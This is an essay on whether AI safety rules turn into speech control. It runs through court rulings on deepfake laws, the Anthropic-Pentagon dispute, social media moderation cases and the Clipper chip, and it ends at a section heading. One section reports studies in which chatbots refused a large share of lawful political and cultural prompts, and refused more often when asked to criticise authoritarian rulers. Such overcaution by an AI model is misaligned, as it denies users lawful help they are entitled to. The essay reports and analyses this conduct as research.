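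The state argued that satirists could add a disclaimer. Mendez treated this as compelled speech and thought it would "kill the joke", as quoted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He also found the law too vague, partly because California couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke it.

On the four questions, the judge accepted that the threat was real but rejected the measure, objected to who could enforce it, and found the limits on their power too weak. Courts are only one audience for safety claims, but the ruling shows that a judge can strike down a safety law without doubting the danger.

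Mendez had ruled against AB 2655 earlier that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. In that case, he accepted the argument that the state law is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered in March, defending the Section 230 ruling and arguing that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment.

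Mendez objected to restricting speech to prevent harm that had not yet happened, which poses a problem for rules about catastrophic risk, such as a rule against AI-generated instructions for a biological weapon. But that rule would have a much better chance of being upheld, because the interest in preventing mass death is at least as compelling as the interest in honest elections, and fact-checking would not prevent the harm.

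Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, are a harder case. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, regularly remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors. The reminder is a compelled statement of plain fact, while the other two requirements concern what the chatbot says or shows. Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* when she let product-liability claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. Parents may well think SB 243's restrictions are worth having, but supporters should defend them as speech rules that protect children, not as protection against catastrophe.

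### Refusals that no law required

Much of the speech control that users encounter comes from companies. An early 2024 essay in Time describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian convicted of obscenity in the 1960s. Both praised Bruce for challenging the limits of free speech but refused to give examples of how he had done it. The essay accepts that chatbots should not provide blueprints for chemical or biological weapons, but it objects to broad and vague definitions of "harm".

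The Future of Free Speech, Mchangama's think tank, has measured such refusals. In 2024 its researchers examined the policies of six major chatbots and tested 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, including transgender athletes and the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts in 2024 and about 25 percent when the researchers repeated the tests in 2025, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an essay by the think tank's executive director on the site of FIRE, a free-speech organisation.

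The researchers deliberately chose difficult subjects, so the figures don't show how often chatbots refuse ordinary requests. Counting refusals also misses answers that are complete but slanted. Still, the drop in refusals suggests that much of the earlier caution was unnecessary, since the companies kept selling chatbots that refused less.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, published a study of how AI models handle political criticism. Its staff used an internet address in Australia to test ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the staff gave the models seven prompts in English, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The prompts concerned authorities in countries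 that permit such criticism and in countries that punish it, and the staff sorted the countries using rankings by the democracy group Freedom House.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* that the models refused 14 percent of requests about permissive countries and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. Anthropic's Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or the leader of China. Someone in Brisbane could therefore get less help protesting against the Chinese government than against the American government, though Australian law allows both.

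The models received the same questions about both groups of countries, so the gap is more informative than a single refusal rate, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. The Board suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed legal risks. Direct pressure is another possibility, and FIRE's essay gives an example. For much of 2024, Google restricted what Gemini would say about the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, after India's government accused the company of breaking the law with an answer that mentioned fascism.

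These studies are good evidence that chatbots withhold lawful speech, and the Indian case shows that a government can make them withhold more. They are very little evidence about the effects of catastrophic-risk rules, because the researchers asked about politics and culture, not pathogens or hacking. Both rounds of the Future of Free Speech tests took place before SB 53 took effect, and nothing in that law could explain why a chatbot protects the king of Thailand but not the king of England.

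A more relevant study would test models before and after a weapons rule took effect. It would ask them about politics, to see whether caution had spread, and about ordinary biology, because an overcautious weapons filter is most likely to obstruct students and doctors. If refusals rose only for detailed questions about making pathogens more dangerous, the rule would be working as intended. If chatbots also became more reluctant to discuss vaccines or immigration, that would be the evidence Sacks and Mchangama's argument now lacks.

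### Government purchases and the Anthropic dispute

Opponents of "safety" can steer AI speech too. In July 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models must not favour. The order cites an image generator, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and to collect documents from vendors about how their models work.

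The order has a reasonable defence. A government may choose what it buys, and few taxpayers want to pay for a chatbot that gets history wrong. The order applies only to federal purchases, and a company can meet part of it by disclosing information such as the standing instructions it gives its model. It also allows a model to express a partisan judgement if the user asks for one.

But the order is more plainly about content than anything in SB 53. An official has to decide whether an answer about race or sex is neutral, and the order names a dogma associated with only one side of American politics. A law that imposed the same test on every chatbot would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. The purchasing condition may have some of the same effect as such a law, because maintaining separate models for the government and for everyone else is expensive. A company that adjusted its main model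 to keep a federal contract would change the answers private users receive, and those users would have no contract or decision to challenge.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government went beyond choosing a product and punished its maker. Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude to the military, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, after Anthropic publicly refused to give way, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

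Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a more permissive supplier, but found that the government had likely broken the law by trying to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising its position. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

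The dispute was only partly about speech, because Anthropic's two restrictions, including a limit on autonomous weapons, governed what the military could do with Claude. But in Lin's preliminary view, the administration, which objects to safety groups as censors, had itself punished Anthropic for speaking. Other AI companies could see what might happen to a supplier that argued with the government in public.

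In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's power to sanction them has few clear limits. Londono contends that this endangers constitutionally protected expression, so limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

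One reply is that the least careful company will ignore a safety law that has no sanctions. Another is that limits on officials already exist, since Lin applied one within weeks. But Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once. A smaller company might quietly change its model instead, and no judge would hear about it. Congress could reduce that danger by writing limits into any law that lets officials restrict or punish an AI company. The law could require officials to name the specific danger in writing and prove it promptly to a judge, and it could forbid them to consider a model's lawful political answers or its maker's public statements. The same limits would apply to a Department of AI under Democrats and to the Pentagon under Republicans.

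## Did earlier online safety measures turn into speech control?

The argument that AI safety will turn into speech control rests largely on what happened to social media. When Sacks called embedded evaluators "Trust & Safety 2.0", he assumed that the first version had silenced lawful opinion with officials' help. Three cases test that claim: American platforms' moderation during the pandemic and the 2020 election, a Department of Homeland Security board that restricted no speech but collapsed fastest, and Britain's Online Safety Act.

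### The pandemic and the 2020 election

Platforms did suppress lawful speech. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Facebook began demoting misleading claims about elections in 2016, removing some health misinformation in 2018, and deleting posts about supposed Covid cures in January 2020. During the pandemic, the big platforms removed or reduced the reach of posts that questioned masks and vaccines, and Facebook demoted posts it considered conspiracy theories about the virus's origin. A month before the 2020 election, several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they believed Russian hackers were behind it.

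Much of what platforms removed was false, and some of it was probably dangerous, but they also suppressed some dissent that deserved a hearing. Hunter Biden's laptop was real, and the FBI and the Department of Energy later concluded that the virus that causes Covid-19 had probably escaped from a laboratory, although other American agencies disagreed. It is harder to say how much of this suppression the government caused.

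Officials varied widely in how hard they pressed the platforms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent examples of misleading posts, and the platforms often asked it to check claims. The FBI warned them about false voting information and a possible Russian leak of hacked documents, and some companies then banned hacked material. Until mid-2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections from hackers, forwarded other people's complaints about election posts. It typically told the companies that it would neither reward nor punish them for their decisions.

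White House staff went much further in 2021, when they pressed Facebook about its rules on vaccine misinformation and pushed it to suppress particular content. One official, annoyed that a post was still up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", referring to the attack on the Capitol that January. Another wrote that the White House was considering its options. White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

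In *Free Speech Win*, the Foundation for Freedom Online, the campaigning group that attacked METR, gives CISA a leading role in "political censorship online". The evidence in *Murthy* points more towards the White House, because angry messages from the president's staff are harder to ignore than complaints CISA forwarded with a disclaimer attached.

### What the Twitter Files showed

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and from December he gave a few chosen journalists access to its internal messages. Their reports, known as the Twitter Files, showed employees struggling to justify blocking the laptop story under the company's rule on hacked material. They also showed that Twitter had quietly limited the reach of some accounts, including that of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who opposed lockdowns. The FBI had regularly sent Twitter lists of accounts it thought were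 breaking the company's rules.

The files were weaker evidence of government orders. Matt Taibbi, who published the first instalment, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision, though he also reported that both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign had asked Twitter to remove posts. In June 2023, when Musk owned Twitter, its lawyers argued in court that the files did not show the government forcing the company to moderate. That argument served Twitter's defense against Trump's lawsuit over his suspension, but Musk had an equally good reason to publish any direct order his journalists found.

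The Twitter Files therefore support the criticism that Twitter used hidden methods and applied its rules inconsistently. They also show that a law enforcement agency routinely complained to Twitter about lawful accounts, which should bother a civil libertarian even if Twitter was free to ignore the complaints. They don't show that the government ran the company's moderation.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlements

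Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration over its contacts with the platforms. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, ordered many officials to stop encouraging platforms to remove lawful posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House, the surgeon general's office and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. It found that the CDC and CISA had "significantly encouraged" them, which it also considered unconstitutional.

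In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It ruled that none of the plaintiffs had *standing*, the right to bring the case, because they could not show that the officials they were suing were likely to harm them in the near future. Their evidence about the past had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on it. Most of them could not show this. The three doctors among the plaintiffs, for example, complained about Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook.

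Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often refused officials' requests. She also criticised Doughty's fact-finding. Doughty had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the exchange he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. But Barrett accepted that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices".

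*Murthy Dissent* (Alito, 2024) concentrated on Facebook and Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist who had the strongest evidence of any plaintiff. It quoted at length from Facebook's communications with the White House. In one exchange, Facebook promised to remove groups that disproportionately spread sensational claims about vaccine risks, while admitting that users' stories about their own experiences were often true. In another, Facebook declined to remove a Tucker Carlson video about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine but said it would demote the video.

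The two opinions disagree about what happened in February 2021. Facebook announced an expansion of its Covid rules early that month, before White House officials began communicating with the company, and Barrett took this to show that it had acted independently. Alito cited a House committee report saying that Facebook started removing posts about a laboratory leak that month after "tense conversations with the new Administration". A Facebook executive later explained that the company had been under pressure "from the administration and others to do more". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove Covid posts and that the pressure was wrong, but also that the decisions were Facebook's own.

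The majority did not decide whether the pressure violated the First Amendment. FIRE, the free-speech organisation, said the Court had "sidestepped" the question. Both sides have since described the case as though the Court had answered that question.

On March 24, 2026, the Trump administration settled with the remaining plaintiffs. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reported that Doughty accepted the agreement the next day. The text, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026), bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. The agreement lasts ten years.

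The agreement is narrow, covering only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. Officials may still give companies information and tell them a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat. The White House is not among the agencies it binds, although White House staff had sent the most aggressive messages.

Senator Eric Schmitt, who started the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general, announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The Missouri Attorney General says that the decree "acknowledges" the censorship. But Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* points out a clause saying that the agreement is not an admission unless the text explicitly says otherwise. The lines Schmitt's side relies on repeat President Trump's executive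 order and the plaintiffs' allegations. Because the two parties already agreed about the past, their settlement is poor evidence of what happened.

Techdirt makes the opposite mistake when it says that the Supreme Court examined the record and found no evidence of censorship. The Court found no evidence for several specific links, such as any contact between the White House and LinkedIn, and expressly declined to rule on the rest. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced another settlement, with Berenson, a plaintiff who said officials had induced Twitter to suppress his speech. The announcement gave no terms, so it adds little.

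The evidence supports part of Sacks's premise. Platforms suppressed lawful dissent, and White House pressure probably made Facebook suppress more of it in 2021. But the platforms had begun moderating this kind of content earlier, under a Republican president, and they often refused officials' requests. No one has shown that the government directed platform moderation as a whole.

On the four questions, most Americans seem to have accepted the threat and the idea of a response in general. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 55 percent wanted the federal government to restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish, and 65 percent wanted technology companies to do so. Democrats supported both much more than Republicans did. These answers suggest that people care who wields the power, but they can't show consent to what officials did in 2021, because hardly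 anyone knew about it. No published rule set out what the White House could ask a platform to remove. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* says the lawsuit uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents. People were learning about the arrangement from its opponents two years after it happened.

### Whether moderation changed trust

Most Americans already suspected social media companies of censorship before the pandemic. Pew found in 2018 that 72 percent thought the companies probably censored political opinions the companies disliked. The figure was 73 percent in June 2020, 77 percent in 2022 and 83 percent in 2024. About nine in ten Republicans already believed this in 2020, so their share had little room to rise. Much of the later increase came from Democrats, after Musk had taken over Twitter. These surveys do not suggest that pandemic moderation created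 the suspicion, though it may have made Republicans angrier without changing their answer.

Republicans had some reason to feel singled out. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as users who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of ordinary people, balanced by party, rated the sites. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced a similar gap. This doesn't prove that Twitter's rule was neutral, but it means that even a fair moderator should expect accusations of bias and needs to publish enough evidence for a sceptic to check its decisions.

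Experiments suggest that the form of moderation also matters. In 2024 Cameron Martel and Rand found that warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, though the effect on them was smaller. In an experiment with about 1,800 Americans that year, Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs found that people on both sides of politics trusted notes explaining the error in a misleading post more than a bare warning that the post was false. The notes resembled those that users write on X, formerly Twitter.

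These experiments measured reactions to single posts, so they can't show whether deleting posts about a laboratory leak made people trust the next vaccine campaign less. Lasting damage of that kind would worry anyone planning for an AI emergency. Some people probably did lose trust, particularly when a theory that Facebook had removed turned out to be respectable, but establishing this would have required surveys that followed the same people from before the deletions.

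### The Disinformation Governance Board

On April 27, 2022, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Its executive director was Nina Jankowicz, who had written a book about Russian disinformation. The department said the board would coordinate its agencies' existing work, such as countering smugglers who lied to migrants about the border, and protect free speech and privacy in the process. It described the board as an internal working group with no power to act by itself.

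Opponents immediately called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's novel *1984*. On May 18, three weeks after the announcement, the department paused the board and Jankowicz resigned. An advisory council concluded in July that the department did not need the board, and Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, abolished it in August.

The board's name helped its critics. "Governance" probably referred to how the department would manage its own staff, but next to "disinformation" it sounded like governing what people say. The name can't be the only reason the board failed, though. Renaming Total Information Awareness didn't save that programme, and Mayorkas could have renamed the board during the pause if that had been the only problem.

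Jankowicz was also an easy target. She had cast doubt on the laptop story in 2020, and opponents circulated a video of her singing about disinformation to a tune from *Mary Poppins*. Much of the abuse was personal and vicious, but critics fairly argued that someone who had publicly misjudged the most famous recent dispute over disinformation was an odd choice to reassure Republicans. Her resignation did not save the board, even though the department asked Michael Chertoff, a Republican former secretary, and Jamie Gorelick, a Democrat, to review it.

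The department's vagueness about the board did more damage. It announced the board before publishing a charter or saying what the board could not do, and Mayorkas admitted within days that officials could have explained it better. By the time they issued a fact sheet, opponents had already described the board in their own terms. In June, two Republican senators released internal documents showing that officials had prepared for a meeting with Twitter executives about working together on disinformation. The documents made the board seem less like an internal committee than the department had claimed, though they did not reveal a plan to police opinion.

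Placement in the Department of Homeland Security made the worst interpretation believable, because the department has armed officers, can detain people, and had monitored protesters and journalists in 2020. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Columbia University's Knight Institute, objected on such grounds, so this was more than a partisan complaint. But that spring CISA, which belongs to the same department, was forwarding complaints about election posts to platforms with little public protest. The department's reputation was therefore not enough to cause an uproar while the public knew little about the work.

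The most likely explanation for the backlash is that the Disinformation Governance Board's vague role and its place in the Department of Homeland Security reinforced each other as causes of suspicion, while its name and director made the story easier to tell. The timing also helped the story, since Twitter had agreed to sell itself to Musk two days before the announcement. Many critics accepted that foreign disinformation was a problem, but they rejected the board and its limits before anyone had clearly described what it would do. Some of the work survived because the advisory council thought the department still needed to counter disinformation, much as parts of Total Information Awareness had survived elsewhere.

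### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government narrowed its online safety plans before they became law. An early version of the Online Safety Bill would have made the largest platforms state how they would treat some material that was legal but harmful to adults, such as the promotion of eating disorders. It did not require them to delete this material, but critics expected them to delete it anyway because the fines were so large. Kemi Badenoch, a Conservative leadership candidate, complained in July 2022 of "legislating for hurt feelings". In November the government dropped these duties and instead required platforms to remove illegal content, enforce their own rules, and give adults tools to filter what they saw.

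The duties to protect children remained. From July 25, 2025, websites carrying pornography or material that encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders had to use reliable age checks to keep children from seeing it. A user might have to upload an identity document or let software estimate their age from a photograph. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

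More than 500,000 people eventually signed a petition to repeal the act. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British user appear to be in another country, rose to the top of the app charts, and one provider, Proton, reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 percent. Yet Ipsos found in August that 69 percent of the public supported the checks, though many of the same people doubted they would work or did not want to hand over their own identification.

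The petition and the polls are compatible, because half a million signatures is a lot for a petition but less than 1 percent of Britain's population. Installing a VPN isn't strong evidence of opposition either, since some users may have supported checks for children but not wanted to show a pornography site their passport. The British public appears to have accepted that the threat was real and accepted the measure, but doubted that it would work. Its unease was mostly about the third and fourth questions, especially which companies would hold people's documents and what would prevent a leak.

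The act nevertheless restricted some political speech. The BBC found that X and Reddit were hiding posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and a parliamentary speech about child sexual abuse, from users who had not proved their age. Companies that feared large fines had applied the rules more broadly than Parliament had asked, as Mchangama's account of cautious companies would predict. Adults could still see the posts after an age check, so the restriction was milder than deletion, but readers who want to remain anonymous may still consider it speech control.

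Ministers sometimes treated these objections as part of the threat. When Nigel Farage's Reform UK party promised to repeal the act, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote that anyone who wanted to overturn it was "on the side of predators". Someone who accepts that children need protection may still object to the way a company checks ages, and accusing that person of siding with child abusers is likely to lose their support.

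Dropping the duties on legal speech for adults probably helped the act keep majority support, although no poll compares the two versions of it. The change did not end the accusation of censorship. The act shows that a safety law can be popular and still suppress lawful speech as a side effect, so defenders can't answer complaints about that suppression by pointing to the polls.

### The American visa policy

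After Trump returned to office, the government began acting against people who had done or studied moderation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) describes how this happened. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would restrict visas for foreign officials responsible for "censorship of protected expression". The internal memorandum behind the policy gave examples such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms. It mostly concerned foreign governments using official power against Americans' speech, which free-speech advocates also dislike.

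In December the State Department widened the policy. It told consular officers to search the work histories of skilled-worker visa applicants for "fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety", and to try to rule applicants with such experience ineligible. Much trust and safety work has nothing to do with political opinion. The title of Techdirt's *Your Job Was Stopping CSAM?* (2025) refers to people who worked to keep child sexual abuse material off the internet.

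Later that month Rubio barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under European law. The others worked for private groups. Imran Ahmed's Center for Countering Digital Hate published research on hate and disinformation and urged advertisers to act on it. Clare Melford's Global Disinformation Index rated news sites' risk of spreading disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg helped targets of online abuse in Germany get posts about them removed. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable.

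A coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations in 47 countries sued in March 2026. On July 14 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it punished only one side of the argument over platform moderation. Foreigners had reason to fear deportation if they wanted more moderation, but not if they wanted less. Some of the coalition's foreign members had stopped speaking in public or attending conferences, which also harmed their American colleagues.

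Boasberg accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. The government's lawyer said the policy applied only to helping foreign governments censor. But the lawyer couldn't connect the private researchers to any foreign state power, and said it would be unfair to judge the policy by the five cases the department had publicised. The ruling is preliminary and did not decide whether any particular person could be kept out of the country. The coalition has since asked the judge to clarify the order and is waiting for a ruling, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by the researchers' lawyers.

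The visa policy is counter-securitization backed by state power. Rubio presented moderators as a threat to Americans' free speech, then used deportation, so the government was punishing speech out of worry about speech control. Deportation is more severe than anything CISA or the CDC had done to the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

### Private moderation as protected speech

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected speech. When a platform removes a post, it is choosing what to associate with, as a newspaper does when it rejects an article. The Supreme Court took much the same view of moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and Boasberg quoted its warning about letting the government change private speech "to achieve its own conception of speech nirvana". On this view, Facebook's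 pandemic moderation was an exercise of free speech, however foolish, and the proper response was to criticise Facebook or leave it.

One answer is that the choice may not really be private. Alito agrees that newspapers may publish what they like, but he notes that a president can't put a newspaper out of business, whereas platforms depend on the government for protection from lawsuits, lenient antitrust enforcement, and help against foreign regulators. A company in that position may do what officials want before they threaten it. Another answer is that a writer rejected by one newspaper can try another, but a doctor restricted by Facebook, Twitter and YouTube has lost most of the online public. Moderation can be lawful under the First Amendment and still be bad for debate, and people who lost their audience may still have reason to complain.

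The first answer justifies strictly limiting what officials may ask of companies and making any requests public. The second justifies competition, clear rules and a right of appeal. Neither justifies punishing moderators, since a government that can deport people for favouring more moderation has far more power over debate than moderators do. The same principle should protect a private AI evaluator who publishes an unwelcome report, until officials start telling the AI company how to respond to it.

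## Encryption and dangerous research: two cases where a security claim met free expression

Platform moderation of posts about masks and laptops is an imperfect guide to how people would receive rules about catastrophic risks such as nerve agents. Two other American disputes are closer comparisons. In the 1990s the government promoted an encryption chip for telephones and proposed to hold the keys, while treating encryption software as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. In 2011 a government advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments on a lethal influenza virus. The encryption policy set off one of the first mass campaigns on the internet, but the request to the journals mostly caused an argument among experts.

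### How the Clipper chip worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long secret number, can read it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. Matt Blaze worked in AT&T's research laboratory at the time. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government worried about criminals using the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The alternative was the Clipper chip. It used a system called *key escrow*, in which the government kept a copy of every chip's key:

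1. When a factory made a chip, officials split its permanent key into two parts. One went to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department.
2. When two people began a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which held its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the permanent one.
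3. Agents with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and read the serial number. They then obtained both parts of the permanent key, unlocked the temporary key and listened.

President Clinton's staff announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993, seven weeks after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) granted that encryption protects privacy and business secrets, but warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use it too. It said the chip gave the police no new powers and that the programme was voluntary. The FBI had made the argument more forcefully in private. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report warning that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for crime.

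The Clipper chip affected free expression only indirectly, since people who think officials may be listening tend to say less. The export rules affected it directly, because even posting free encryption software on the internet counted as export. A company could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. These rules also gave the government a way to promote the chip. The White House (1994) announced in February that companies would be able to export products containing the chip to most countries.

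### Who opposed it

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by supporters of strong encryption, reports that NIST asked for public comments on the plan and received 320, of which two were favourable. More than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition at a time when few households had internet access. Apple, IBM and Microsoft joined privacy groups in writing to Clinton.

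Kehl and colleagues say that politicians of both parties opposed the chip, although the five they name are all Democrats. Other sources offer better evidence of conservative opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) keeps a transcript in which *The 700 Club*, a conservative Christian television programme, warned its viewers about the chip in October 1993. Conrad Burns, a Republican senator from Montana, argued for looser encryption rules because he said electronic commerce depended on them. Voters could therefore hear objections from both sides, and several prominent Democrats disliked a plan that a Democratic president was promoting.

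A poll of 1,000 Americans reported in March 1994 (Time, 1994) found that two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve the police's ability to tap them, and 80 percent opposed the Clipper chip when pollsters told them about it. The second figure shows how people reacted to a short description of a chip that many of them had probably never heard of before. Opinion could also change with events. A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a mailing list reported that most Americans wanted laws against encryption. The pollster Witt (2001) then supplied the full wording of the question, which the first report had left out, in *Majority of Americans want anti-encryption laws, poll says*.

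Most organised opponents accepted that the threat was real. The companies and privacy groups that wrote to Clinton acknowledged that the police and intelligence agencies had legitimate needs, but rejected the measure, partly because it seemed unlikely to work. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

Many opponents also distrusted the agencies involved. The NSA, which intercepts communications, had designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. Outside experts invited by the government examined the cipher and found no significant weakness. But their report could not reassure people who worried about the key holders, both of which belonged to the executive branch. The privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg told the television news programme MacNeil/Lehrer that Clipper was "a proposal for surveillance". This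 was counter-securitization because it presented the government's protection against crime as the danger.

The limits were fairly strict on paper, since agents needed legal authority and neither agency could unlock a call alone. Opponents worried more about what would come next, and the White House gave them some reason to. When asked whether it might eventually restrict stronger encryption by law, it said only that it would consider the question in a wider review, and that Americans had no automatic right to unbreakable commercial encryption. Documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* later showed that the FBI believed Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory. Critics who suspected that the system would not stay voluntary were right about what the FBI wanted, although Congress never passed a mandate. People who fear that modest AI rules will expand can fairly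 cite this case.

### The flaw and the collapse

In 1994 Blaze discovered how to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only after receiving an access field that looked valid. It could test the field only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data to reveal errors. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, someone could try random fields on their own chip until one passed, which would take roughly that many attempts. The call would then have strong encryption and an access field the police could not use.

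*The New York Times* put the discovery on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow still met its basic design objective and remained strictly voluntary. The reply didn't address Leahy's objection. If criminals were free to use other encryption, the plan depended on their being careless, with or without the flaw.

The government had already adopted the chip as a federal standard, and it pursued key escrow for another three years. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys, and renamed the policy "key recovery". That autumn it offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build key recovery into later products. By late 1997 it had effectively abandoned the policy, and in September 1999 the White House removed almost all restrictions on exporting encryption sold to the public.

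Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to the chip. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that the plan would have failed anyway because it required expensive hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers did the most to defeat the plan. A trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, so foreign buyers had alternatives. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, said in his interview that industry was the biggest factor and that officials were more receptive to its arguments than to those about privacy. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and thought the administration had given up because the country was "up in arms" about privacy.

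Eleven interviews conducted 25 years later are weak evidence, but McConnell was close to the decision, and the long delay after Blaze's paper supports his account. The explanations also overlap. American companies expected to lose foreign sales because foreigners would not trust the American government with their keys. Distrust of the government therefore mattered a great deal, even if officials noticed it mainly as a threat to exports.

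The danger was slow to appear. Blaze reports that American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. That count leaves out any wiretap the police didn't attempt because they expected encryption to defeat it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that the serious harm was only now beginning.

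### *Bernstein v. United States*

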